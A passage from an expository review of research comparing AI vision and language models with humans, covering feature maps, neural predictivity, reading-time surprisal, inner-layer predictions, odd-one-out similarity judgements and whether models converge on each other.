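| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82% | 0.48 |

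The ceiling on κ matters little here, because it could be as high as 0.78 between observers who score 72% and 80%. Yet the scores show no steady trend across generations. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest κ of all 45 models tested, and its immediate successor has one of the lowest among the commercial models. The four Opus models made only 14 to 18 errors each, so these swings depend on a few silhouettes and could easily be noise. With a score of 0.59, Opus 4.6 is about as typical as the most typical person in the group, rather than more human than people are. People's own scores, each measured against the other nine, ranged from 0.31 to 0.62.

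### The parts of a picture that people use

The formula for comparing which features of a picture people and networks use doesn't include accuracy, so a decline on this measure can't be an arithmetical side effect of changes in accuracy. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human data from an online game called ClickMe. The player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and the game shows only those parts to a neural network, which tries to name the object. Combining many players' marks gives each pixel a score equal to the probability that someone marked it. The game produced maps of these scores for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. People tended to mark parts of the face on animals and the working part of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

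To make a comparable map for a network, Fel and colleagues calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change its output. They ranked the pixels in each map by importance and measured the correlation between the rankings. They then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players, so a network that matched people as well as people matched each other would score 100%.

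Among 84 networks, DenseNet121 scored best, at only 38%. Among more accurate networks, the match with people declined as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Linsley and colleagues reported the same pattern in their 2025 review. The best match there came from a ResNet50 trained to withstand tiny alterations designed to fool it, and more accurate networks matched people much less well because they relied on things like background textures and watermarks.

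The maps have weaknesses. People tend to mark the middle of a picture, so Fel and colleagues tested how well the average of all the human maps predicted each individual one. Only half of the 84 networks did better than this average, which ignores what is in the picture. A network's sensitivity to tiny changes in a pixel may also differ from how much it relies on that pixel, and players may not mark the parts their own vision depends on.

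Fel and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a further experiment that tested performance directly. They took 200 photographs and revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players of a similar game had marked as important. 199 people had just over half a second to decide whether each image showed an animal, and the networks did the same task. The researchers then compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the picture became visible. The more accurate networks again matched people less well, and BagNet33 matched them best.

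This trade-off may arise because networks see objects better by seeing them differently from people. Fel and colleagues consider it just as likely that the latest gains in accuracy came at least partly from shortcuts. ImageNet contains wrong labels, and a network can raise its score by learning quirks of the collection. If so, the networks are drifting away from people because they fit one test too closely, and a better test might show less divergence.

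### Predicting neurons

As networks become more accurate, their match with monkey neurons also rises and then falls. In the results that Linsley and colleagues reviewed, it peaks at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Those results come from Brain-Score, which fits a linear formula to predict the neurons' responses from each layer of a network, then correlates the predictions with the responses. Neurons respond somewhat differently each time a monkey sees the same picture, so researchers divide the correlation by its noise ceiling. The network's score is that of its best layer.

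Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, and submitters often don't say how they trained it, so the fall might have come from an odd selection of networks. To check this, Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library that implements them in a standard way. About 30% of these were as accurate as people, and four, all from the EVA family, were more accurate. The decline appeared in this set too, where EVA-02 did no better than the older MobileNetV3.

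They also examined which features of a network went with a better match to neurons. Below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data matched better. Above it, none of the features they tested made a detectable difference, including the number of layers, the number of parameters and the type of network. They infer that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. The result doesn't establish this, since a real relationship could be too weak to detect among networks that are all highly accurate.

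Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, used recordings from two monkeys that show which part of a picture drives a neuron. The monkeys looked at different points in the same picture, 256 for one animal and 49 for the other, so that each neuron responded to one part of the picture after another. The researchers combined the responses into a map and tested how well 135 networks could predict it. ConvNext tiny, with an image-recognition accuracy of 74.3%, predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger ResNet with an accuracy of 84.9%. The monkeys' neurons responded strongly to faces, some other objects and cues that go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units in the larger network responded strongly to the background.

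These recordings are a narrow sample. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and all the neurons came from areas chosen because they respond to faces. But the decline also appeared in three Brain-Score datasets with different pictures, so it doesn't depend on this sample alone.

### Training networks to use human features

Fel and colleagues tested whether greater accuracy itself forces networks away from human vision, in which case making a network more human-like should make it less accurate. They used a training method they call the *neural harmonizer*. Ordinary training penalises a network for naming the wrong category. The harmonizer adds a second penalty for the difference between the network's map of important pixels and the ClickMe map for the same photograph. It compares the two maps at several levels of blur, so the network has to match both broad regions and details.

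Harmonization raised a vision transformer's match with people's ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. Three other networks also matched people better, although the accuracy of one hardly changed.

The training rewarded agreement with ClickMe maps, so better agreement is less informative than improvements that the training didn't reward. In the animal experiment, harmonized networks used partly revealed pictures in a more human-like way. Linsley and colleagues then harmonized six networks with data from human players and compared them with monkey neurons. In all three sets of recordings, these networks on average predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network did.

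Networks of this size, at least, can therefore be accurate without diverging from humans. But nobody in these studies harmonized a model as large as CLIP, which Fel and colleagues say would be expensive and might require more human maps.

### Why scaling studies disagree

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) object to conclusions drawn from ready-made networks, because these differ in design, data and training method all at once. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying their width, their depth and the number of training pictures, from one per category up to the full collection. They then compared each network with neurons from four areas along the primate visual pathway, and with primates' behaviour. For behaviour, they measured whether the network and the animals mixed up the same objects.

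They fitted a curve to each kind of score, where 1 is the highest score possible and C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

The first curve rises towards a perfect match with behaviour, while the second levels off at a match of 0.48 with neurons, however much computation goes into training. The exponents determine how fast the scores approach these limits. For behaviour, ten times as much computation removes only about 13% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. The prediction of a near-perfect match is therefore a long extrapolation.

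Gokce and Schrimpf found that extra training pictures improved models' match to visual brain areas and behaviour more than extra parameters did. They estimate that most additional computation should go into data, with the number of pictures seen growing in proportion to C^0.7 and the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.3, where C is total computation. Scaling improved the match to behaviour and to areas late in the visual pathway more than the match to early areas.

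*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports more favourable results for larger models. It compares DINOv3, a family of networks that learn from images without labels, with human brain scans. Larger versions came to resemble the brain after less training, and they predicted activity in the later, more abstract visual areas more accurately. During training, the match appeared first for areas close to the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and later for areas further away.

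As networks improve, their match with the brain falls in one line of research, levels off in another and rises in a third. Some of this conflict may come from the statistics. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve that can rise and level off but can't fall, so it would show a plateau even if scores had begun to fall slightly. Linsley and colleagues traced the best neural match at each level of accuracy, which can fall while the average stays the same. The two teams also ordered networks differently. Linsley and colleagues used accuracy, while Gokce and Schrimpf used computation, and a better training recipe can raise a network's accuracy without using more computation.

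The teams also studied different ranges of networks. Gokce and Schrimpf's scaling curves come mainly from networks trained on two collections of one to two million pictures each, while Linsley and colleagues included networks trained on vast collections from the internet. A decline that begins only with the most heavily trained networks would therefore appear only in the second group. This can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 also learned from a huge collection and its larger versions did better. But the DINOv3 comparison used recordings from people instead of monkeys, and brain scans combine the activity of many neurons. A network could get better at matching that combined activity while getting worse at predicting single neurons.

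Another possible cause is what the networks learn from. Most of the networks in Linsley and colleagues' studies were trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, which rewards using any background cue that reveals the category. DINOv3 learns without labels, but that alone doesn't explain its results, since the self-supervised networks that Linsley and colleagues tested in 2023 also learned without labels and showed the same trade-off as the rest. The content of the pictures matters too. Versions of DINOv3 trained on photographs of the kind people take matched the brain better than versions trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. Gokce and Schrimpf likewise found that training on pictures of places helped less than training on a broad range of objects, and that training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

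## Reading times and word prediction

As language models improved, they at first matched human readers better, and then less well. Vision networks' match with monkey neurons also rose and then fell. Researchers can compare language models with readers word by word, because people slow down at words they don't expect and a language model gives every word a probability.

### From a word's probability to its reading time

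A word's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Training penalizes a model by this same quantity, so a better base model gives words lower surprisal on average. John Hale and Roger Levy developed surprisal theory in the 2000s, which holds that the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal.

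Researchers usually measure reading time in one of two ways. In self-paced reading, a participant presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the participant's eyes rest on each word.

To test a model, researchers compute its surprisal for every word of a text that people have read. They then fit a regression, a formula that predicts each word's reading time from a weighted sum of its properties. The first version, called the baseline, contains properties that affect reading in any context, such as the word's length and how common it is. Many researchers also include the properties of the two previous words, because a difficult word can slow people down after they have moved past it. They then add surprisal, fit the regression again and calculate

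ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

The log-likelihood is higher when the regression assigns higher probability to people's reading times. ΔLL is the increase in log-likelihood from including the model's surprisal, and a higher ΔLL means a closer match with readers.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Many readers don't know where Elvis was born. Suppose that a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1% and a large one gives it 80%. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 4.6 and 0.22. Suppose also that the regression predicts 300 milliseconds for a word of this length and frequency, plus 10 milliseconds for each unit of surprisal. It then predicts 346 milliseconds using the small model's surprisal and 302 using the large one's.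 If readers average 345, the small model gives the better prediction of reading time, even though it is worse at predicting the word.

If the large model's surprisal were lower by the same proportion on every word, it would predict reading times just as well. Researchers fit a separate regression for each model, so halving every surprisal value would double the weight on surprisal and leave the predictions unchanged. The fit gets worse only if surprisal falls by a much larger proportion on some words than on others.

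### Better prediction, then a worse fit

In most studies up to about 2020, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared simple word-counting models with an older type of neural network and found that the models' fit to reading times improved linearly with their ability to predict text.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. In both the GPT-Neo family and Meta's OPT family, the smallest model fitted human reading times best and every larger model fitted worse than the one before it. They tested five GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and eight OPT models, with 125 million to 66 billion. The pattern held for self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and for eye-tracking data from ten people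 who read 67 newspaper editorials.

Their baseline included word length and position but not word frequency. Rare words slow people down in any context, so a small model might have done well just because its surprisal follows word frequency closely. But frequency doesn't explain the whole decline. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) used a baseline of word length, word frequency and how often each word follows the one before it, and scored each regression on text that was not used to fit it. Surprisal's contribution still shrank as models got larger in 18 of 24 combinations of model family and dataset.

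Larger models usually also predict text better, so Oh and Schuler next tried to separate the effect of size from that of training. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), they used eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, and their developers saved copies at many points during training. Most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point larger models fitted no worse than smaller ones, but by the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, each model fitted worse than the next smaller one.

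Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, the largest of them the size of the smallest Pythia model. The fit of the very smallest models levelled off without declining, and they ended up matching readers less well than somewhat larger models did. So a model can be either too weak or too strong to resemble a reader. The earlier studies had mostly tested models in the range where fit improves as models get stronger, and the later ones tested models in the range where it declines.

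Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12. The best-fitting models were trained on two billion tokens, roughly twenty times that number. Oh and Schuler note that adding word frequency to the regression could move the peak.

The fit to reading times can decline with model size without declining from one generation to the next. OPT came out three years after GPT-2, and the smaller OPT models predicted text and fitted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size. But developers have usually made new generations larger and trained them on more text, and both changes eventually reduce the fit. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on up to 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the amount at which the Pythia models fitted reading times best. The evidence for the decline comes from base models released between 2019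 and 2023, so applying it to today's models is an extrapolation, and post-training may change the fit again.

### Superhuman memory

Oh and Linzen argue that larger models match human reading times less well because they can predict words that readers can't. They attribute this advantage partly to long-term memory. Models learn from far more text than people do and can sometimes repeat a passage word for word after seeing it only a few times. For one sentence in a reading dataset, Llama 3 gave high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the correct one, Carrington, which few ordinary readers could have guessed.

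Oh and Schuler's 2022 analysis gives some support to this explanation. Names were among the kinds of words on which the fit worsened most as models grew, for every model family and both datasets, followed by other nouns and adjectives. On these words, average surprisal typically fell by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, so the largest gave them over four times the probability. On modal verbs, such as "could", it fell by less than 1 bit. The regressions compensated for the larger models' low surprisal by giving it more weight, and so predicted too little reading time on names and too much on some common words.

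However, readers may have other reasons to slow down at names. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that people take longer over a name such as "Elvis Presley" than over "a singer" because the name calls up more associations. A reader who fully expects "Presley" after "Elvis" may still slow down there. If so, giving the model an ordinary person's knowledge wouldn't remove the mismatch.

Evidence from expert readers is harder to explain this way. Oh and Linzen describe a 2026 study by Škrjanec and Demberg, who gave language models extra training on specialised text, such as biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training improved the models' match with readers who knew the subject, but too much made it worse. We would expect this if a model fits best when it knows about as much as the reader.

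A related explanation concerns rare words in general. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Oh and colleagues, which found that word frequency accounts for the decline. Models with more parameters and more training data are better at predicting rare words, so the surprisal of those words falls too low to match the time people spend reading them. Names are often rare, so this explanation covers much of the same evidence as the memory explanation. It identifies the words on which models and readers diverge, and superhuman memory would be a reason for that divergence.

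Oh and Linzen also attribute the mismatch to short-term memory. Most language models are transformers, which can use a record of every earlier word in a window of thousands of words or more. Unlike a person's memory of a text, that record doesn't fade. When a passage is repeated, models give its words probabilities near one the second time, while people predict them less accurately. People also struggle with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but surprisal predicts only slight difficulty. A model may be able to keep both readings available at once.

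Many of these results show that models differ from people without showing that the difference grows. The Pythia models all had a window of 2,048 tokens, so window length can't explain why their fit to reading times fell during training. How well a model uses the text in its window may change, because transformers learn to copy from earlier text only after a good deal of training. Studies that directly changed a model's memory provide better evidence. In several of them, surprisal fitted reading times better when researchers gave the model only a few recent words or made it rely more on recent ones, although Oh and Linzen cite one study with the opposite result.

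Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary. They propose timing people as they read sentences about real people and places, then asking them whether they knew the facts. If long-term memory causes the mismatch, a large model should match informed readers well and uninformed readers badly. They also suggest training models on 100 million words or less, but nobody yet knows whether that would remove the mismatch.

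### Simple statistics of short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times on ordinary text mostly follow each word's probability given the one or two words before it. Researchers can estimate this probability by counting *n-grams*, which are sequences of *n* words. Models learn these simple statistics early in training and then learn more complex patterns, which take their predictions further from reading times. This explanation doesn't depend on how much a model knows.

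Michaelov and Levy base this on how fast people read. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare the movement. They calculate that a reader must start preparing to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of first looking at the word before it. At that point the brain is still processing the previous word's meaning. The decision to move on therefore can't always depend on a full understanding of the text so far, but it could depend on which words have just appeared.

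Michaelov and Levy first calculated n-gram surprisal from six collections of text, which ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. They compared it with eye-tracking data from the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short passages. Surprisal based on single words or pairs generally correlated most strongly with reading time, and the correlation fell with each longer sequence. For single words and pairs, counts from larger collections fitted reading times at least as well as counts from smaller ones. So more data does not by itself make predictions less like readers' predictions if the method stays simple.

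They then examined copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training. For each copy, they measured how closely surprisal followed n-gram surprisal and how closely it followed reading times, and found that the two measures rose and fell together. They repeated the analysis with two other model families and with data from people who read a whole novel. When the n-grams were word pairs and reading time was the time spent on a word before first leaving it, the correlation between the two measures was between 0.97 and 0.99 in every case.

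These high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because many properties of a model change together during training, and any property that peaks at about the same time as the fit to readers would correlate highly with it. Michaelov and Levy also used plain correlations, without the usual baseline. Common words are mostly short, so part of the match between word counts and reading times may come from word length.

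Riccio and Maturo's results also count against the simplest version of the explanation. Their baseline included surprisal based on word pairs, yet adding the models' surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in 79 of 80 combinations of model and dataset. Reading times must therefore depend on more than this word-pair measure captures, although longer word sequences or better counts might capture the rest. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that n-grams explain everything, and they accept that more distant context affects reading.

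If superhuman memory causes the mismatch between models and readers, a model with an ordinary reader's knowledge and memory should match readers best. If Michaelov and Levy's word-sequence explanation is right, even that model might match eye movements less well than a cruder one, because the eyes move on before the reader has taken in the whole context. Reading times would then measure an early, shallow stage of human prediction. A large model's predictions could fit reading times poorly and still resemble the ones people reach after a little more thought.

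### Predictions from the inner layers

The most developed reply to the claim of divergence is that researchers have looked in the wrong part of the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers normally compute surprisal from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues computed surprisal from every layer of 21 models, the largest with 66 billion parameters.

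They did this in two ways. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, and the model's final step turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for every possible next word. The *logit lens* applies this final step directly to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Since earlier layers may encode information differently, the *tuned lens* first applies a correction to each layer, which its developers trained to bring that layer's predictions close to the model's final ones. Neither method uses data from people. Kuribayashi and colleagues then put each layer's surprisal into a regression with word length and frequency.

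For ordinary reading, the last layers were usually among the worst, but the best depth depended on what the researchers measured. One measure came from the Maze task, in which a person chooses between two possible next words at every step and so has to process each word more fully. Another was the N400, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives the average ΔLL, multiplied by 1,000, across the layers in each of three parts of the network, using the tuned lens.

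| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stories, self-paced reading | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Ten stories, Maze task | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| Sentences from novels, eye tracking | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Sentences from novels, N400 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |

Which layers best match human reading also depends on the text. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes another study, in which early layers matched ordinary reading better, while deeper layers matched people's difficulty with complicated grammar.

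Kuribayashi and colleagues then compared models by their best layer instead of their last. Fit no longer declined with size, and on average larger models fitted both reading times and the N400 slightly better than smaller ones. The exception was the Maze data for the ten stories, which larger models fitted worse whichever layer the researchers used. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, more human-like predictors, and that researchers have underestimated how human-like large models are.

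Choosing the best layer makes the test easier, especially for large models. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, so the larger ones generally had more chances to get a high score by luck. Riccio and Maturo also point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose each best layer with the same data they used to score it.

Luck can't explain the whole result. The averages in the table include every layer in each part of the network, not just the best-scoring one, and they still show that early layers fit ordinary reading better than late ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that, with the logit lens, typically around 80% of the large models' inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same model family. They reported this only for five datasets on which inner layers had changed the results most. There is therefore good evidence that early layers match ordinary reading, but it is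 less certain that large models' early layers match it better than small models' do. To find out, researchers could choose the layer with one set of texts and score it with another. Riccio and Maturo chose layers this way, but as a control for a different question, so their results don't answer this one.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers was closer to surprisal based on word pairs, and that this similarity faded steadily with depth. They suggest that early layers match readers because both make limited use of context, which in people comes from limited working memory. But Michaelov and Levy's explanation would also predict this result. A large model may contain a simple predictor of short sequences that matches eye movements, even though the text it produces depends on the last layer and diverges from readers' predictions.

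Riccio and Maturo tested whether the way a prediction develops through a model's layers is related to how long people take to read a word. For each word, they calculated the surprisal at every layer and the average depth at which it changed. People took longer to read words whose surprisal settled in later layers than equally surprising words whose surprisal settled early. The effect disappeared when the order of the layers was shuffled, so it depends on how the prediction develops. But it gave only about 2% of the improvement that ordinary surprisal gives, and it varied so much between datasets that they could not be confident of a gain on a new one.

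### Languages other than English

Most of this research uses English, but the first sign of the reversal in large-scale comparisons came from Japanese. In 2021, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that better language models did not always match Japanese readers more closely. Oh and Schuler suggest this may be because researchers had timed Japanese readers on phrase-like units, while the models predicted smaller pieces.

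In their later study, Kuribayashi and colleagues used eye-tracking data from 13 languages and five sizes of a multilingual model. The layer that best fit the reading data came before the last in 85% of cases, but it was usually deeper in the network than in English. In several languages, larger models fit worse even when inner layers were used, so the evidence against the claim that larger models diverge from humans is weaker outside English. The researchers think the multilingual models may be partly responsible, since some evidence suggests that such models process other languages through English in their middle layers.

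In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) compared surprisal with a layer's whole list of numbers as predictors of reading times in five languages. In English, lists from early layers better predicted the first moments of looking at a word, and surprisal better predicted the total time on a word. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and similar single-number measures often did as well as the full lists or better. Any resemblance between early layers and early stages of human reading may therefore not hold for readers in general.

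### Brain responses to language

Michaelov and Levy cite a 2026 study by Michaelov and Bergen, which found that better language models were better at predicting the N400, a brain response, but no better at predicting reading times. This fits the idea that eye movements depend on simple statistics, while slower responses depend on more of the context. If so, later models could match readers' brain responses more closely while matching their eye movements less closely.

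Lin and Schuler tested 17 models on functional MRI (fMRI) recordings from the brain's language areas, using data from 78 people who listened to stories and a smaller group who read short passages. In both groups, surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity less well. This complicates the explanation based on speed. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds, so it should capture slow processing as well as fast, and larger models should match it better if speed were the whole explanation. However, the trend was looser than for reading times, and for the passages it was no longer statistically significant when Lin and Schuler averaged the recordings across people.

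Other brain researchers have reached the opposite conclusion by predicting brain activity from a model's whole list of numbers for each word or sentence, rather than from surprisal. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models that predict the next word better also predict brain responses better, and the best come close to the noise ceiling.

Larger models, however, have longer lists. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers for each token, while the 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 9,216. With enough numbers, a regression can find combinations that happen to fit the recordings. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, controlled for this with untrained networks of the same sizes, up to 66 billion parameters. These networks produce equally long lists but have learned nothing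 about language. After this control, larger models predicted both reading times and fMRI recordings less well than smaller ones did. At least part of the apparent convergence with the brain therefore came from the length of the lists, not from what larger models had learned.

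## Which things seem alike, and whether models converge on each other

Larger models can seem to match people's brains better just because their internal lists of numbers are longer. Psychologists have a way of comparing concepts that avoids this problem, because it needs only answers to simple questions about which things are most alike. With enough answers, researchers can work out how a person or a model arranges a whole set of concepts. They can also compare models with each other. Better models are often more alike, but that doesn't mean they are more like people.

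### From odd ones out to a map of concepts

In the *triplet task*, a person sees three objects, such as an owl, a parrot and a tank, and picks the odd one out. Choosing the tank implies that the person sees the owl and the parrot as the most similar pair. The choice is less obvious with a taxi, a bed and an owl. One person might pick the owl because it is alive, and another the bed because it doesn't move. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) describes THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. No choice counts as correct, so a model is scored on how often it chooses as people do.

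Researchers work out a vision network's choice from its representations, which are the lists of numbers it produces for the pictures. They calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. The network's *odd-one-out accuracy* is the share of triplets on which it makes the same choice as a person, and guessing would score one third.

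With language models, researchers can just ask. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, tested 77 models with openly published parameters on 128 THINGS concepts. Each question named one item and asked which of two others was more like it. An algorithm then placed the concepts as points in a 30-dimensional space, moving them until items that the model judged alike were close together. For *n* concepts and *d* dimensions, a reliable map needs roughly

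*n* × *d* × log₂(*n*) = 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 answers

Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 from each model to allow for noise.

The human map came from the THINGS choices. Two maps can have the same arrangement but differ in scale or orientation, so Studdiford and colleagues first shifted, rotated and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes analysis. They then calculated

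R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching points) / (total squared spread of the human map)

A model with exactly the human arrangement would score 1. Every map has 30 dimensions, so large models have no advantage from their longer internal lists of numbers.

People chose among three pictures, while models chose between two words. Studdiford and colleagues say the two versions of the task give comparable maps. If they don't, the mismatch probably lowers every model's score, which matters more for judging how close the best models come to people than for ranking the models.

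### Which language models have human-like maps

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Studdiford and colleagues also examined four models whose developers had published versions from successive stages of post-training. The match with people generally improved after training on example replies and on people's preferences between replies, but changed less after training on problems with checkable answers. These results contrast with the finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's responses in psychology experiments.

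Part of the improvement may come from models understanding the question better. A base model may name an item for reasons unrelated to similarity, which adds noise to its map. Models that scored higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also had more human-like maps (a correlation of 0.68). Instruction tuning drew members of a category closer together and moved different categories apart, but less noisy answers could produce this pattern even if the model's concepts hadn't changed.

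A model's match to people correlated at 0.45 with its number of parameters and at 0.33 with its amount of training text, when each was considered alone. Neither made a detectable difference once the analysis included all the factors together. The width of the network (how many numbers it uses for each token inside its layers) and the length of text it can take in were still associated with a closer match. Models trained on images as well as text had less human-like maps, other things being equal, but the sample contained few of them.

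Newer models have tended to be wider, with more post-training and longer inputs, so these results give some reason to expect their maps to be more human-like. But Studdiford and colleagues didn't track model families over time, and the largest model they tested had 42 billion parameters.

Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute for this measurement. The best predictor was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied, difficult tasks. Its scores correlated at 0.74 with how closely models matched people, which accounts for 55% of the variation (0.74²). For MuSR, a reasoning test, the correlation was 0.36, which accounts for only 13%. Some base models had much less human-like maps than their high BIG-Bench Hard scores suggested.

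### Vision networks, monkeys and people

Accuracy was an even worse guide for vision networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found a correlation of only 0.099 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices in triplets of images. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did do better on triplets where category membership settles the answer, so the triplet format doesn't explain the weak correlation. But they weren't better at predicting what people choose when several answers are reasonable.

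Muttenthaler and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Among networks of the same design, agreement with people varied considerably with the training objective. Design made little difference when the objective was the same, even between networks with very different ImageNet accuracies. Studdiford and colleagues summarise the overall result as strong effects of training data and objective and almost none of design or size. A new generation of vision networks could therefore make more or less human-like similarity judgements because its developers changed the objective, regardless of any change in accuracy.

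A network's choices and its representations can also differ in how closely they resemble those of humans. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, compared over 200 networks with macaques, children and adults from the United States, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In each task, the participant saw a sample and chose the picture that went with it. One task depended on what the pictures showed, another on how regular the shapes were, and the most abstract on relations between things. The more abstract the task, the more the choices of both networks and monkeys differed from those of adults.

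Yet the networks' representations shared structure with those of every human group. Li, Henderson and colleagues used *representational similarity analysis*, which tabulates how different each pair of items is for each participant or network, then correlates the tables. A person and a network can have nearly identical tables and still make opposite choices. For example, if the person's distances from the sample to two options are 0.49 and 0.51, and the network's are 0.51 and 0.49, the person will pick the first option and the network the second if each picks the closer one. The networks may also have suitable representations but lack a way to use them for abstract comparisons.

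Li, Henderson and colleagues suggest that networks that don't behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of human development or evolution. If so, networks' choices might shift from monkey-like to adult-like as the networks improve. But networks and monkeys can fail the same task for different reasons, and similar tables are only weak evidence that networks and people use overlapping strategies.

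### Like people, or like each other

Whether models are becoming more like people is a separate question from whether they are becoming more like each other. Suppose that two older and two newer models each pick the odd one out in five triplets:

| Triplet | Most people | Older model A | Older model B | Newer model A | Newer model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl, parrot, tank | tank | tank | tank | tank | tank |
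| leek, vase, bed | leek | leek | bed | vase | vase |
| taxi, airbag, parrot | parrot | taxi | parrot | airbag | airbag |
| banjo, lion, car | lion | lion | car | banjo | banjo |
| bed, tank, stew | stew | bed | stew | stew | stew |

On the five triplets, the newer models agree with each other more than the older models do, and with people less. The older models each agree with most people on three triplets and with each other on one. The newer models agree with each other on all five and with most people on two.

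Two models that each have very high agreement with people must also agree with each other. If they match the most common human choice on fractions *p* and *q* of the items, they must match each other on at least *p* + *q* − 1. That minimum is 80% when both match people on 90% of items, but only 20% when both match on 60%, as the older models here do. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people, since two identical models can both be completely unlike people.

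### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared representation, whatever their design or type of data, because they all model the same reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are the pictures and sentences that networks are trained on.

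Their main measure compares neighbours. For each item in a dataset, they find the *k* other items whose representations are closest to it in one network, do the same in another network, and count how many appear on both lists:

score = average over all items of (shared neighbours / *k*)

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by looking at each image's neighbours, the other images that a network represents most similarly. Networks that could do a wider range of visual tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. Huh and colleagues then gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with the vision networks, although neither kind of network had to learn from the other's data.

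The highest of these scores was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours per item on a set of 1,024 items, so the resemblance is far above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

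Researchers have proposed three reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general networks have less room to differ. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, so large networks are less likely to each settle on a different, needlessly complicated solution.

For a simplified world, Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together would represent similarity, apart from a constant, as

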